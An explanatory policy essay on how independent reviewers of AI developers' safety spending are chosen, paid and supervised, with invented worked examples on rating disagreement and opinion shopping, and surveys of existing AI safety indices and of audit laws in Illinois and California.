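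Kim and colleagues partly challenge that result. They found that providers disagree more at the industry level about private companies, and in countries where a few owners typically control a company. They suggest that providers rely more on industry benchmarks when a company discloses little. Both results can hold, because publishing more may reduce the influence of a company's peers on its rating while giving providers more of its own conduct to disagree about.

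More disagreement among rating providers after a developer discloses its spending on a safety pledge may be a good sign. Providers can do little but repeat the figure if the developer publishes only a total of 11%. If it also publishes the individual spending items, they may report three different shares, showing readers that the result depends on how safety spending is defined.

### The same split in a safety ledger

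The invented ledger shows how the three parts would apply to safety spending. The developer's safety share depends on how a rating provider treats the $900 million that the developer spends on post-training, out of its $10 billion R&D budget.

| Treatment of post-training | Safety spending (US$ million) | Safety share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excluded | 1,100 | 11% |
| Half counted | 1,550 | 15.5% |
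| All counted | 2,000 | 20% |

Providers differ in scope when one leaves out post-training and another counts all of it. Two providers that both count the safety-related part can still differ in how they measure it. One that uses the share of training examples about safety (30%) would report 13.7%, and one that uses the share of staff time (45%) would report about 15%. The provider that counts half of post-training may be guessing.

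These differences can offset each other. Suppose the second provider counts all post-training but also finds $60 million of laptops and office networks in the security row and removes them. It reports 19.4%, 8.4 points above the first provider's 11%. The difference in scope adds 9.0 points, and the difference in measurement subtracts 0.6. A reader who saw only the two totals would not know that the providers disagreed about the laptops.

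Weights don't affect the share of spending that goes to safety, because each safety dollar counts once. A provider that considered alignment research especially valuable could count those dollars twice, but the result would no longer be a share of spending. Weights matter when a provider combines spending with other indicators. For example, a provider might score developers A and B out of 100 on their safety spending and on how well their safeguards work.

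| Developer | Spending score | Safeguards score | Overall, equal weights | Overall, 70% on spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 75 | 40 | 57.5 | 64.5 |
| B | 40 | 80 | 60 | 52 |

The two providers agree on every underlying figure, but B ranks higher with equal weights and A ranks higher once spending carries more than about 53% of the weight. A provider that wants to inform readers about spending should therefore publish the share on its own.

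### Current ratings of AI developers

Several organisations now rate AI developers on safety without being hired by them. The broadest rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts read evidence up to 3 June 2026 and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew. They could weigh the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

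Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, using 30 yes-or-no indicators based on eight promises that companies made from 2023 onwards. They relied only on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They modelled their method on Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which uses 100 indicators to score how much developers disclose about building, testing and distributing their models. SaferAI, a non-profit, rates the safety frameworks that developers publish and updated its ratings in July 2026.

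| Rating | Who produces it | Closest it comes to spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute, a non-profit | Whether a company supports outside safety research, including with money |
| SaferAI's ratings | SaferAI, a non-profit | None of the four main headings covers it |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | A Stanford research centre | Disclosure of resources such as the compute used to build a model |
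| White House study | Researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford | Whether a company resources or empowers its trust and safety team |

None of these ratings measures the share of a developer's money, compute or staff that goes to safety. The Future of Life Institute says it chose indicators for which there is meaningful public evidence, and that it can't assess, for example, investment in protecting models from theft.

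Donors can also create conflicts for these providers. The Future of Life Institute's best-known donors are Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Elon Musk, who gave $10 million in 2015. Musk's company xAI received an F in the 2026 index, so his gift does not appear to have helped its grade. Non-profits and universities can take money from technology companies or their shareholders, so a reader should check each provider's donors before treating that provider as independent.

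Four developers appear in both the index and the White House study.

| Developer | AI Safety Index, 2026 | Rank of the four | White House study, evidence to 2024 | Rank of the four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 1 | 80.0% | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 2 | 83.3% | 1 |
| Google (DeepMind in the index) | 2.01 (C) | 3 | 76.7% | 3 |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 4 | 66.7% | 4 |

The order is almost the same in both columns, although their evidence is 17 months apart and the companies may have changed in that time. SaferAI and the Transparency Index cover narrower questions, so their rankings need not match either column.

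Only Anthropic and OpenAI change places. In the White House study, OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators and Anthropic 24. Wang and colleagues had two people score every company separately, and the two scorers disagreed on 117 of 480 scores, or about seven per company, before the team settled the differences by discussion. The team attributes much of this disagreement to the vague wording of the promises. If the discussion of one indicator had gone the other way, the two companies could have tied.

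Anthropic's lead in the index comes from several domains. The largest difference is in governance, where Anthropic got a B and OpenAI a C. That domain covers a company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers, which the White House indicators do not address. Converting the letter grades back into points suggests that governance accounts for slightly over a third of the gap between the two companies. This part of the disagreement arises because the two assessments cover different topics. But Anthropic would still lead without the governance domain, so the rest must come from the other domains, the experts' judgement or the passage of time.

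The companies ranked differently again on the one indicator that touches on safety resources. Wang and colleagues gave Google, but not Anthropic or OpenAI, credit for empowering its trust and safety team. To earn the point, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources, authority to deal with risks, or both. Google earned it by building safety assessments into its process for launching models and by letting the team use a full range of tools against malicious users. A company could therefore earn the point by showing only that its team had authority, without disclosing a budget.

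A developer that publishes little does badly in both ratings. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence, even though the company might have kept its promise privately. The Future of Life Institute sends companies a survey, and one of the 37 indicators in its rating is whether they returned it. In 2026 xAI failed to return the survey for the first time and fell from fourth place to seventh, though its other weaknesses may explain most of the fall. Spending heavily on safety would probably not raise a developer's score if it disclosed nothing.

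The index could also have a rater effect, since an expert who trusts a company may grade it generously in every domain. Outsiders can't test for this because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. The institute does tell experts to grade against absolute standards rather than rank the companies, which should limit the influence of peer groups. The White House study had the opposite problem because it applied one list to very different businesses. Many companies received full marks for watermarking audio and images because their models produce neither.

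These four ratings are also not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and much of its evidence to assess safety frameworks, though its own panel did the grading. The institute also drew on Stanford's safety benchmarks. Rishi Bommasani worked on both the Transparency Index and the White House study. If all four ratings praised the same developer, that would be less persuasive than praise from four teams that had gathered their own evidence.

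### Telling bias from honest disagreement

Honest disagreement and bias can look the same in a single opinion. If a paid reviewer reports a safety share of 15% and an unpaid one reports 11%, the paid reviewer may have flattered its client, or it may just count half of post-training as safety spending. The difference shows only across many opinions. If reviewers use the same definition, an honest reviewer's figures should be higher than other honest reviewers' about as often as they are lower, while a biased reviewer's figures should tend to favour whoever pays it.

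A researcher could therefore compare commissioned ratings with uncommissioned ones by looking at how two providers rate the same companies. Comparing average ratings alone would mislead, because companies that pay for a rating may be better than those that don't. In the invented example below, provider P has some of the developers as clients and provider Q has none.

| Average safety share reported | P's clients | Other developers | Difference |
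| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provider P | 14% | 11% | 3 points |
| Provider Q | 12.5% | 10.5% | 2 points |

Q also gives P's clients higher figures, so they probably do spend more. Only the remaining 1 point suggests favouritism. Even that could be innocent if clients show P records that Q never sees, so the researcher should also check whether P's figure for a developer jumped when that developer became a client.

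A similar test to this one exists for ESG ratings. After large credit rating agencies bought ESG providers, some rated companies were already paying customers of the new owner. According to Kim and colleagues, Li and others (2024) found that these companies' ESG ratings were likely to be biased upwards. The companies were paying for credit ratings, not ESG ratings, which suggests that a commercial tie elsewhere in the group can be enough to bias a rating. This also weakens the argument that ESG providers are free of such conflicts because their customers are investors. However, the finding doesn't show how large the bias would be in reviews of safety spending.

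AI safety ratings don't yet allow a similar test, because no developer commissioned any of the main public ones. Anthropic pays Accenture's Faculty, while METR uses its donors' money, so their reviews may offer a first comparison if both answer the same question about the same records. But one developer and two reviewers would be far too few to separate bias from an ordinary difference of opinion.

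The small number of leading developers is a lasting obstacle. Suppose each reviewer's honest error has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, a measure of how widely the errors spread. The gap between a paid and an unpaid reviewer would then have a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 2 points at the usual level of statistical significance, a researcher would need

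(2.8 × 4.2 / 2)² ≈ 35 developers

With only nine, the test could reliably detect a bias only if it were about 4 points or more. A reviewer could report 13% every year for a developer that spends 11%, and the comparison would show nothing unusual. Repeating the test annually would help less than it seems, because the same reviewers would have the same habits each time.

Better records would at least make the test possible. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked developers about their financial, governance and commercial ties with each outside evaluator. If developers answered such questions consistently, researchers could sort evaluations by who paid for them.

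### How disagreement rewards opinion shopping

Honest disagreement becomes a problem when a developer can choose which opinion to publish. Suppose the true safety share is 11%, and every reviewer is right on average but makes independent errors that follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points. A developer that asks one reviewer can expect a figure of 11%. If it asks three and publishes the highest, it can expect

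11 + (3 × 0.846) ≈ 13.5%

The 0.846 is the average value of the largest of three draws from a standard normal distribution. The table shows how the expected figure grows with the number of reviewers and the size of their errors.

| Opinions obtained | Standard deviation of 1 point | 3 points | 5 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11.0% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 11.6% | 12.7% | 13.8% |
| 3 | 11.8% | 13.5% | 15.2% |
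| 5 | 12.2% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| 10 | 12.5% | 15.6% | 18.7% |

A developer's gain from shopping among firms is proportional to the spread of their honest errors, so halving the spread halves the gain, even if the developer approaches just as many firms. The second and third opinions raise the figure more than later ones do, so a developer can benefit without a long search.

The effect on a pledge can be larger than these averages suggest. If the developer had promised 13%, a single reviewer would have about a 25% chance of wrongly confirming that it kept its promise. With three reviewers, the chance that at least one would wrongly confirm it would be 58%.

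Reviewers read the same documents and may have similar training, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best of three figures would average about 12.8% rather than 13.5%. A reader who knew that the developer had consulted three firms could also discount the published figure, but the developer has little reason to mention the other two.

A developer can raise its reported safety figure more by choosing a reviewer for their definition of safety spending than by looking for one whose error happens to be favorable. If three reviewers treat post-training in the three ways shown earlier, the developer can pick the one who counts all of it and be certain of reporting 20%. This adds 9 points, compared with 2.5 from a favorable error. Choosing by definition is also easier, because reviewers can describe how they treat post-training in a first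 meeting, before anyone has examined the accounts.

### Several raters or one standard

The obvious way to stop developers from shopping for favorable reviewers is to make every reviewer use the same standard. This would also help developers that want to improve. Berg and colleagues warn that companies may invest less in better conduct when ratings diverge, because they can't tell which changes anyone will notice. For example, moving $100 million from office security to alignment research might raise a developer's rating from one provider and leave its rating from another unchanged.

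Several of the same researchers nevertheless oppose a single standard for ESG ratings. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that it would make an imperfect measure permanent, encourage companies to manipulate it and remove the incentive to develop a better one. The danger seems at least as great for AI safety, where the important work changes quickly. A standard written in 2023 might have left out the monitoring of AI agents, and developers would then have had a reason to spend on the work it did include.

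Several opinions can also be more accurate than one if readers see all of them. If three independent opinions each have an error of 3 points, their average has an error of about 1.7 points. Some evidence suggests that raters also improve each other. Kim and colleagues describe research by Chen and others (2025), who found that established ESG providers disagreed less after a new one entered the market in 2010.

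But averaging works only for random errors. The rater effect means some errors follow a pattern, and differences over definitions aren't errors. If two providers exclude post-training and one includes it, their average is 14%, which fits neither definition of safety spending.

Berg and colleagues suggest a better division, based on the kind of disagreement. They think providers can legitimately differ on scope and weights, because readers have different values, but they see differences in measurement as a problem wherever there are facts to establish. They recommend common categories for the underlying data, from which providers would be free to build their own ratings.

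This approach suits safety spending. Developers could publish their ledgers with a common set of rows and agree on one way to count chip-hours, price them and assign idle time. Each rating provider could then total the rows it considers safety. A developer could still quote the provider with the broadest definition, but readers could see what that definition added.

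## Other ways of choosing and paying reviewers

A developer that hires its own reviewer selects the firm, pays it, agrees with it on what it will examine and decides whether to keep it. If someone else pays the reviewer but the developer can still dismiss it or narrow its assignment, the reviewer still has good reason to please the developer. The table shows who would usually hold each of these four powers under five designs.

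| Design | Selects the reviewer | Pays | Sets the scope | Can dismiss the reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Levy and common pool | The pool's managers | All developers, through the levy | The pool's managers | The pool's managers |
| Random assignment | A draw from an approved list | The developer or a pool, at a fixed price | Whoever runs the list | Whoever runs the list |
| Investors or insurers | The investor or insurer | The investor or insurer | The investor or insurer | The investor or insurer |
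| Public inspectors | A government agency | Taxpayers, or companies through legal fees | The law and the agency | The government |
| Developer payment under a supervisor | The developer | The developer | The developer, above a legal minimum | The developer; the supervisor can also bar the firm |

Under every design, the developer still holds the payroll records and computing logs. METR takes no fee from OpenAI but still works there on narrow terms, so each design would also need a law or contract that gives the reviewer access.

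### A levy and a common pool

If developers pay reviewers through a common pool, no single developer can reward a lenient reviewer with more work. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a fund that would select and pay the outside assessors who test AI models. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. According to the article, the top companies' capital spending ranges from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. That is in the same range as the average audit fee of a company in the S&P 500 share index.

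An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would publish the qualifications that assessors need and the methods it accepts. Assessors would have to stop working with a company after a set period, and could report attempted interference through a protected channel. The proposal concerns tests of models, but a fund could pay for reviews of safety spending in the same way.

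Developers could capture the fund together. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to convene the founding members and provide the first money. Companies that set up the fund in this way could influence who runs it and which assessors qualify. They could also threaten to leave if contributions stayed voluntary. No developer could buy a favourable opinion for itself, but all of them would gain from a rule that counted post-training as safety work. A compulsory levy would remove the threat to leave, and a board with a majority from outside the industry would make capture harder.

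Koivula and Tlaie take their model from German boiler inspection. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and killed one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first of the TÜV inspection organisations. Owners who insured each other's boilers presumably wanted inspectors to find faults, because they shared the cost of an explosion. AI developers don't share losses like this, and each might be content with a lenient fund if it treated competitors just as leniently.

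### What a levy would raise

A levy of 0.1% on the invented developer's $10 billion R&D budget would raise

0.001 × $10,000 million = $10 million a year

This is less than 1% of the $1.1 billion the developer plans to spend on safety. The table compares it with some real costs to show what the money could buy. Brundage and colleagues give the price of an audit at the second of their four assurance levels. They also give the annual budget of the UK's AI Security Institute, which is £66 million, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. The estimate for a state registry of AI auditors comes from the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an early version of a bill that has since become law.

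| Item | US$ million |
| --- | --- |
| One AAL-2 audit | 1 or more |
| California's registry of AI auditors, per year | 5–10 |
| Levy on the invented developer, per year | 10 |
| METR's funding commitments over six months of 2026 | about 71 |
| UK AI Security Institute, per year | about 86 |

One developer's levy would cover about 12% of the institute's budget, so nine developers of the same size could pay for all of it. But the institute has more than 100 technical staff and does far more than audit companies, so the price of an AAL-2 audit is a better guide to what a spending review might cost. By that measure, $10 million is plenty for one developer. However, if the pool cost as much to administer as California expected its registry to cost, it would need several contributors before it had much left for reviews.

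A levy on real developers' budgets would raise similar sums. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, so a 0.1% levy on that alone would have raised about $5.9 million.

R&D seems a better base for the levy than capital spending. A developer that rents its chips may report little capital spending however much compute it uses, because rent is normally an operating cost. However, developers can already raise their reported safety share by reporting a smaller R&D total, and a levy on R&D would give them another reason to do so. If the invented developer left out employees' everyday model use, its levy would fall from $10 million to $7 million. The levy should therefore be based on the R&D total in audited accounts rather than the one in the safety report.

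### Random assignment and the Franken amendment

The managers of a pool might favour firms they know. Choosing the firm at random prevents both this and opinion shopping. Random assignment was one part of the reform in Gujarat that cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

A draw also ignores ability, so it could assign a ledger full of alignment projects to a firm that knows little about alignment research. A firm that gets its share of the work regardless of quality has less reason to improve, unless somebody re-checks its work. Because a draw also makes control over the approved list valuable, established firms may lobby to keep newcomers off it.

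After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress came close to requiring that credit rating agencies be assigned rather than chosen by the issuer. Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* describes the proposal, under which a public utility or self-regulatory organisation would have chosen the agency for each structured finance product, such as a mortgage security. Section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, required the SEC to study this idea and then introduce it unless an alternative would serve the public and investors better, but it also let the SEC judge whether a rule was necessary or appropriate.

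SEC staff wrote the *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012), and its cover carries a notice that the Commission had expressed no view on the findings. According to the law firm Orrick, the staff compared assigned ratings with two other options: paying agencies in ways that reward accuracy, and changing an existing SEC programme. The programme was meant to encourage agencies to rate securities without being hired by the issuer. The staff recommended a roundtable as the next step, and the SEC held one on 14 May 2013.

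The SEC did not set up an assignment system, and it does not appear to have published a single reason for this. The discretion in section 939F probably explains much of it, because the agency could keep studying the proposal without ever rejecting it. A legislature that wanted random assignment for AI reviewers would do better to write the system and a start date into the law.

### Insurers, investors and public inspectors

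An insurer that covers a developer's losses could lose money if a reviewer flatters the developer, so Brundage and colleagues call insurers natural clients for auditors. But after an accident, an insurer also gains from harsh findings, because evidence that the developer misdescribed its safeguards may let the insurer refuse the claim. An insurer also has little interest in safety spending that doesn't change the number of claims it expects, so it might not care if a developer promised 20% of its compute to safety research and gave 2%.

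Insurance may not address the most serious risks either. Brundage and colleagues think it suits the everyday use of AI systems better than the development of frontier models, where the risks are fundamentally uncertain. Koivula and Tlaie add that insurers will struggle to offer discounts for good assessments when one failure could cause losses around the world. They want laws that make developers clearly liable for harm, so that developers have more to insure against.

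If investors pay the reviewer, the developer no longer controls the fee. But as with credit ratings, investors may want a particular answer, and few will pay for a report that others can read for free.

Public inspectors have no commercial reason to please anyone, and a law can give them the power to demand records. Tax authorities already examine payrolls and research expenses, so a government can easily do the accounting part of a spending review. But a government that buys a developer's systems for its armed forces, or wants the company to beat foreign competitors, may not welcome a critical report. Another may use inspections to punish a company that has opposed it. Ministers can also cut an inspectorate's budget, and public salaries make it hard to recruit people whom AI developers want to hire. Brundage and colleagues favour bodies that have public authority but pay more than the government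 does, though to supervise auditors rather than to audit developers directly.

### Supervising reviewers that developers pay

Legislators have usually let companies keep paying their reviewers but regulated the reviewers. The best-known case followed the collapse of Enron, an American energy company. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and, in Koivula and Tlaie's account, ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client.

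The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 gave a committee of independent directors, instead of the managers who prepare the accounts, the power to hire and dismiss the auditor of a company listed in the United States. The audit firm cannot sell most kinds of consulting to the same client, and its lead partner must hand over to a colleague after five years. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms, and can fine them or bar them from the work. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory levy, which does not pay for the audits themselves.

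These changes arrived together, so their separate effects are hard to measure. Brundage and colleagues cite research showing that financial audits improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings, and other work suggesting that publishing the terms of an audit may help. But supervision can fail if inspection plans leak. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle SEC charges that it had altered past audit work after obtaining stolen information about which audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. A supervisor of AI reviewers would need to keep its list of planned inspections secret.

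Changing the lead partner limits personal loyalty, but the firm still wants to keep the client. Hiring a different firm addresses this, though the new firm has to learn how the developer classifies its projects and may miss errors in its first year.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises reviewers of bonds that carry the EU's green label. Bond issuers still choose and pay these reviewers, but the reviewers must register with ESMA and manage their conflicts of interest. ESMA can fine them or withdraw their registration. It is too early to tell whether supervision makes their opinions stricter. The permanent regime replaced a transitional one in June 2026, when fewer than 40 issuers had used the label.

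Rose doubts that strict regulation is the right remedy for green bond reviewers. He argues that it tends to keep new firms out, favour established ones and reduce the quality of information, as he thinks it did with credit rating agencies. He would let investors sue reviewers for false or misleading statements, so that careful firms gain a better reputation. In Becker and Milbourn's study, credit ratings became less informative as competition grew, which gives some reason to doubt that keeping new firms out makes information worse.

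Liability would also suit some safety pledges better than others. Lenders who bought a safety bond might have a claim against the reviewer, but nobody bought anything because of OpenAI's compute promise in 2023. A small non-profit reviewer also could not pay a large judgment. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors with little capital would refuse to examine the riskiest systems, and they suggest limited legal protection for auditors that follow good practice.

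### Independence rules and the shortage of reviewers

Brundage and colleagues want progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that avoid direct dependence on developers. They do not recommend a particular model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. They also propose rules for reviewers that would apply no matter who pays.

| Source of conflict | Proposed rule | Difficulty or exception |
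| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares | Lead auditors own no direct stake in the company; others on the audit disclose theirs | Former employees of private companies may be unable to sell quickly; many investment funds hold shares indirectly |
| Job moves | A cooling-off period between working for the developer and auditing it, in both directions | Recent employees could do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor |
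| Other services | Strict separation between audits and work such as consulting | Large firms sell many services |
| Reliance on one client | No client provides a material share of the firm's revenue | The usual limit of 10 or 15% may be too low for AI |
| Fee | Payment does not depend on the findings | The auditor may still hope for future work |

A government that strictly enforced all of these rules might find hardly anyone left to do the reviews. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full-time to assess the safety of frontier AI, and many other experts own shares in the developers.

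The limit on revenue from one client would be especially hard for specialist firms to meet. A firm that reviewed all nine companies in the AI Safety Index for equal fees, and did no other work, would get about 11% of its revenue from each, which would break a 10% limit. A large accounting firm would meet the limit easily, but it is also more likely to sell the same developer tax advice or software. A strict revenue limit combined with a weak rule on other services would therefore push the work towards firms with more business to lose outside the review.

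Brundage and colleagues reply that exceptions can be narrow and public. A former employee could explain how a computing cluster works without deciding what the audit concludes, as long as the auditor justifies the arrangement and discloses it prominently. They concede that a lead auditor might act as a front for a subcontractor who does the real work, which is one reason they want lead auditors to sign their findings. They also suggest training academics, many of whom have the technical skills and could use the income.

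The reply is stronger for spending reviews than for audits of AI systems. Accountants can do most of the work, and many of them have no stake in an AI developer. A few trained academics without shares in the company could classify a sample of 59 projects, so a shortage of AI experts is a weak reason to relax the rules on who leads the review.

### The audit law in Illinois

Illinois was the first US state to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, covers developers of the largest models if they had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each developer must publish a frontier AI framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. From 2028, each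 must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the section of the Act that contains these duties.

The developer selects the auditor and may pay it, but the fee cannot depend on the results, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Anthropic could not hire Goodfire as its auditor if it still holds its $1 million investment in the company. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic is a harder case, because a shared business may not count as an interest "in the other party", and the Act does not define the term. The Act's audit provisions also do not ban consulting or require developers to change auditors, so a developer could replace a critical firm after one year or keep a friendly one indefinitely.

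The disclosure rules are stronger. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Its report, signed by the lead auditor, must describe any material departures from the law, the methods and evidence it used, and any conflicts of interest among its staff. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with appropriate redactions, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer must describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows. It can therefore redact a trade secret, but it cannot withhold an unfavourable report entirely.

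Critics asked who would be qualified to audit developers. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* quotes John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, who said he saw nothing in the bill to prohibit "my next-door neighbor" from being an auditor. Legislators then tightened the wording, and the final Act requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. TechNet, a technology industry group, still objected that private firms would make highly subjective judgements about safety. Auditing a developer largely against its own framework reduces this subjectivity, but it also makes the audit easier to pass for a developer that promises little.

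Spending is not among the ten subjects a framework must cover, so an auditor could complete the work without calculating a safety budget. But the Act requires developers to comply with their frameworks, so if a developer's framework promised 20% of its compute to reducing catastrophic risk, the audit would probably cover that promise. The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. An exaggerated spending figure might break that rule, unless the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A claim about "safety" in general would be harder to challenge, because the Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as certain kinds of incident that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

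### California's two laws

California approved two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate reviewers without requiring developers to hire them. The first, GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating expert reviewers, called independent verification organizations. These organizations may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the companies they assess, as long as it does not depend on the results. Each must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes in funding that affect its independence.

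An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to write a minimum standard and an advanced one, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Under the final law, each reviewer proposes its own measures and methods when it applies for designation. This leaves room for better methods, but it could also let a developer choose the designated reviewer whose definitions suit it best. The agency must also consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, who know the technology but have an interest in criteria their employers can easily meet.

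The second law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates the registry. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law on AI. Reasonable pay from the audited company does not by itself breach the independence rules. Auditors may not review their own work, so a firm that designed a developer's system for coding safety projects could not then audit that system. Auditors may not assign anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months, and nobody may negotiate for a job there during the audit. Earlier versions also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months afterwards, but legislators dropped that rule, so an auditor can now accept a job there the day after the audit ends. Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's standards count as meeting the law's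 independence rules.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who hires the reviewer | The developer, every year | The developer, if it wants a review | The company that needs the audit |
| Who may pay | The developer | The assessed company | The audited company |
| Who can remove a reviewer from the market | Nobody named in the audit provisions | The state agency, by ending its designation | The state agency, by striking it off the registry |
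| Main disclosure | Summary and redacted report, to the public | Methods and funding changes, to the state | Auditor's details, to the public; audit report, to the company |
| Whether spending is covered | Not by name | Not by name | Only if another state law brings it in |

Under all three laws, the developer chooses and pays the reviewer. MLex (2026) expects California's two laws to prepare the way for compulsory audits, and a later law could assign auditors at random from the registry's list of qualified firms. A smaller change would bring spending into the Illinois audit. Legislators could add an eleventh subject to the framework, the money, compute and staff that the developer gives to managing catastrophic risk, and require the developer to publish the definitions it uses. The auditor would then have to test those figures every year, though the developer would still choose the auditor.
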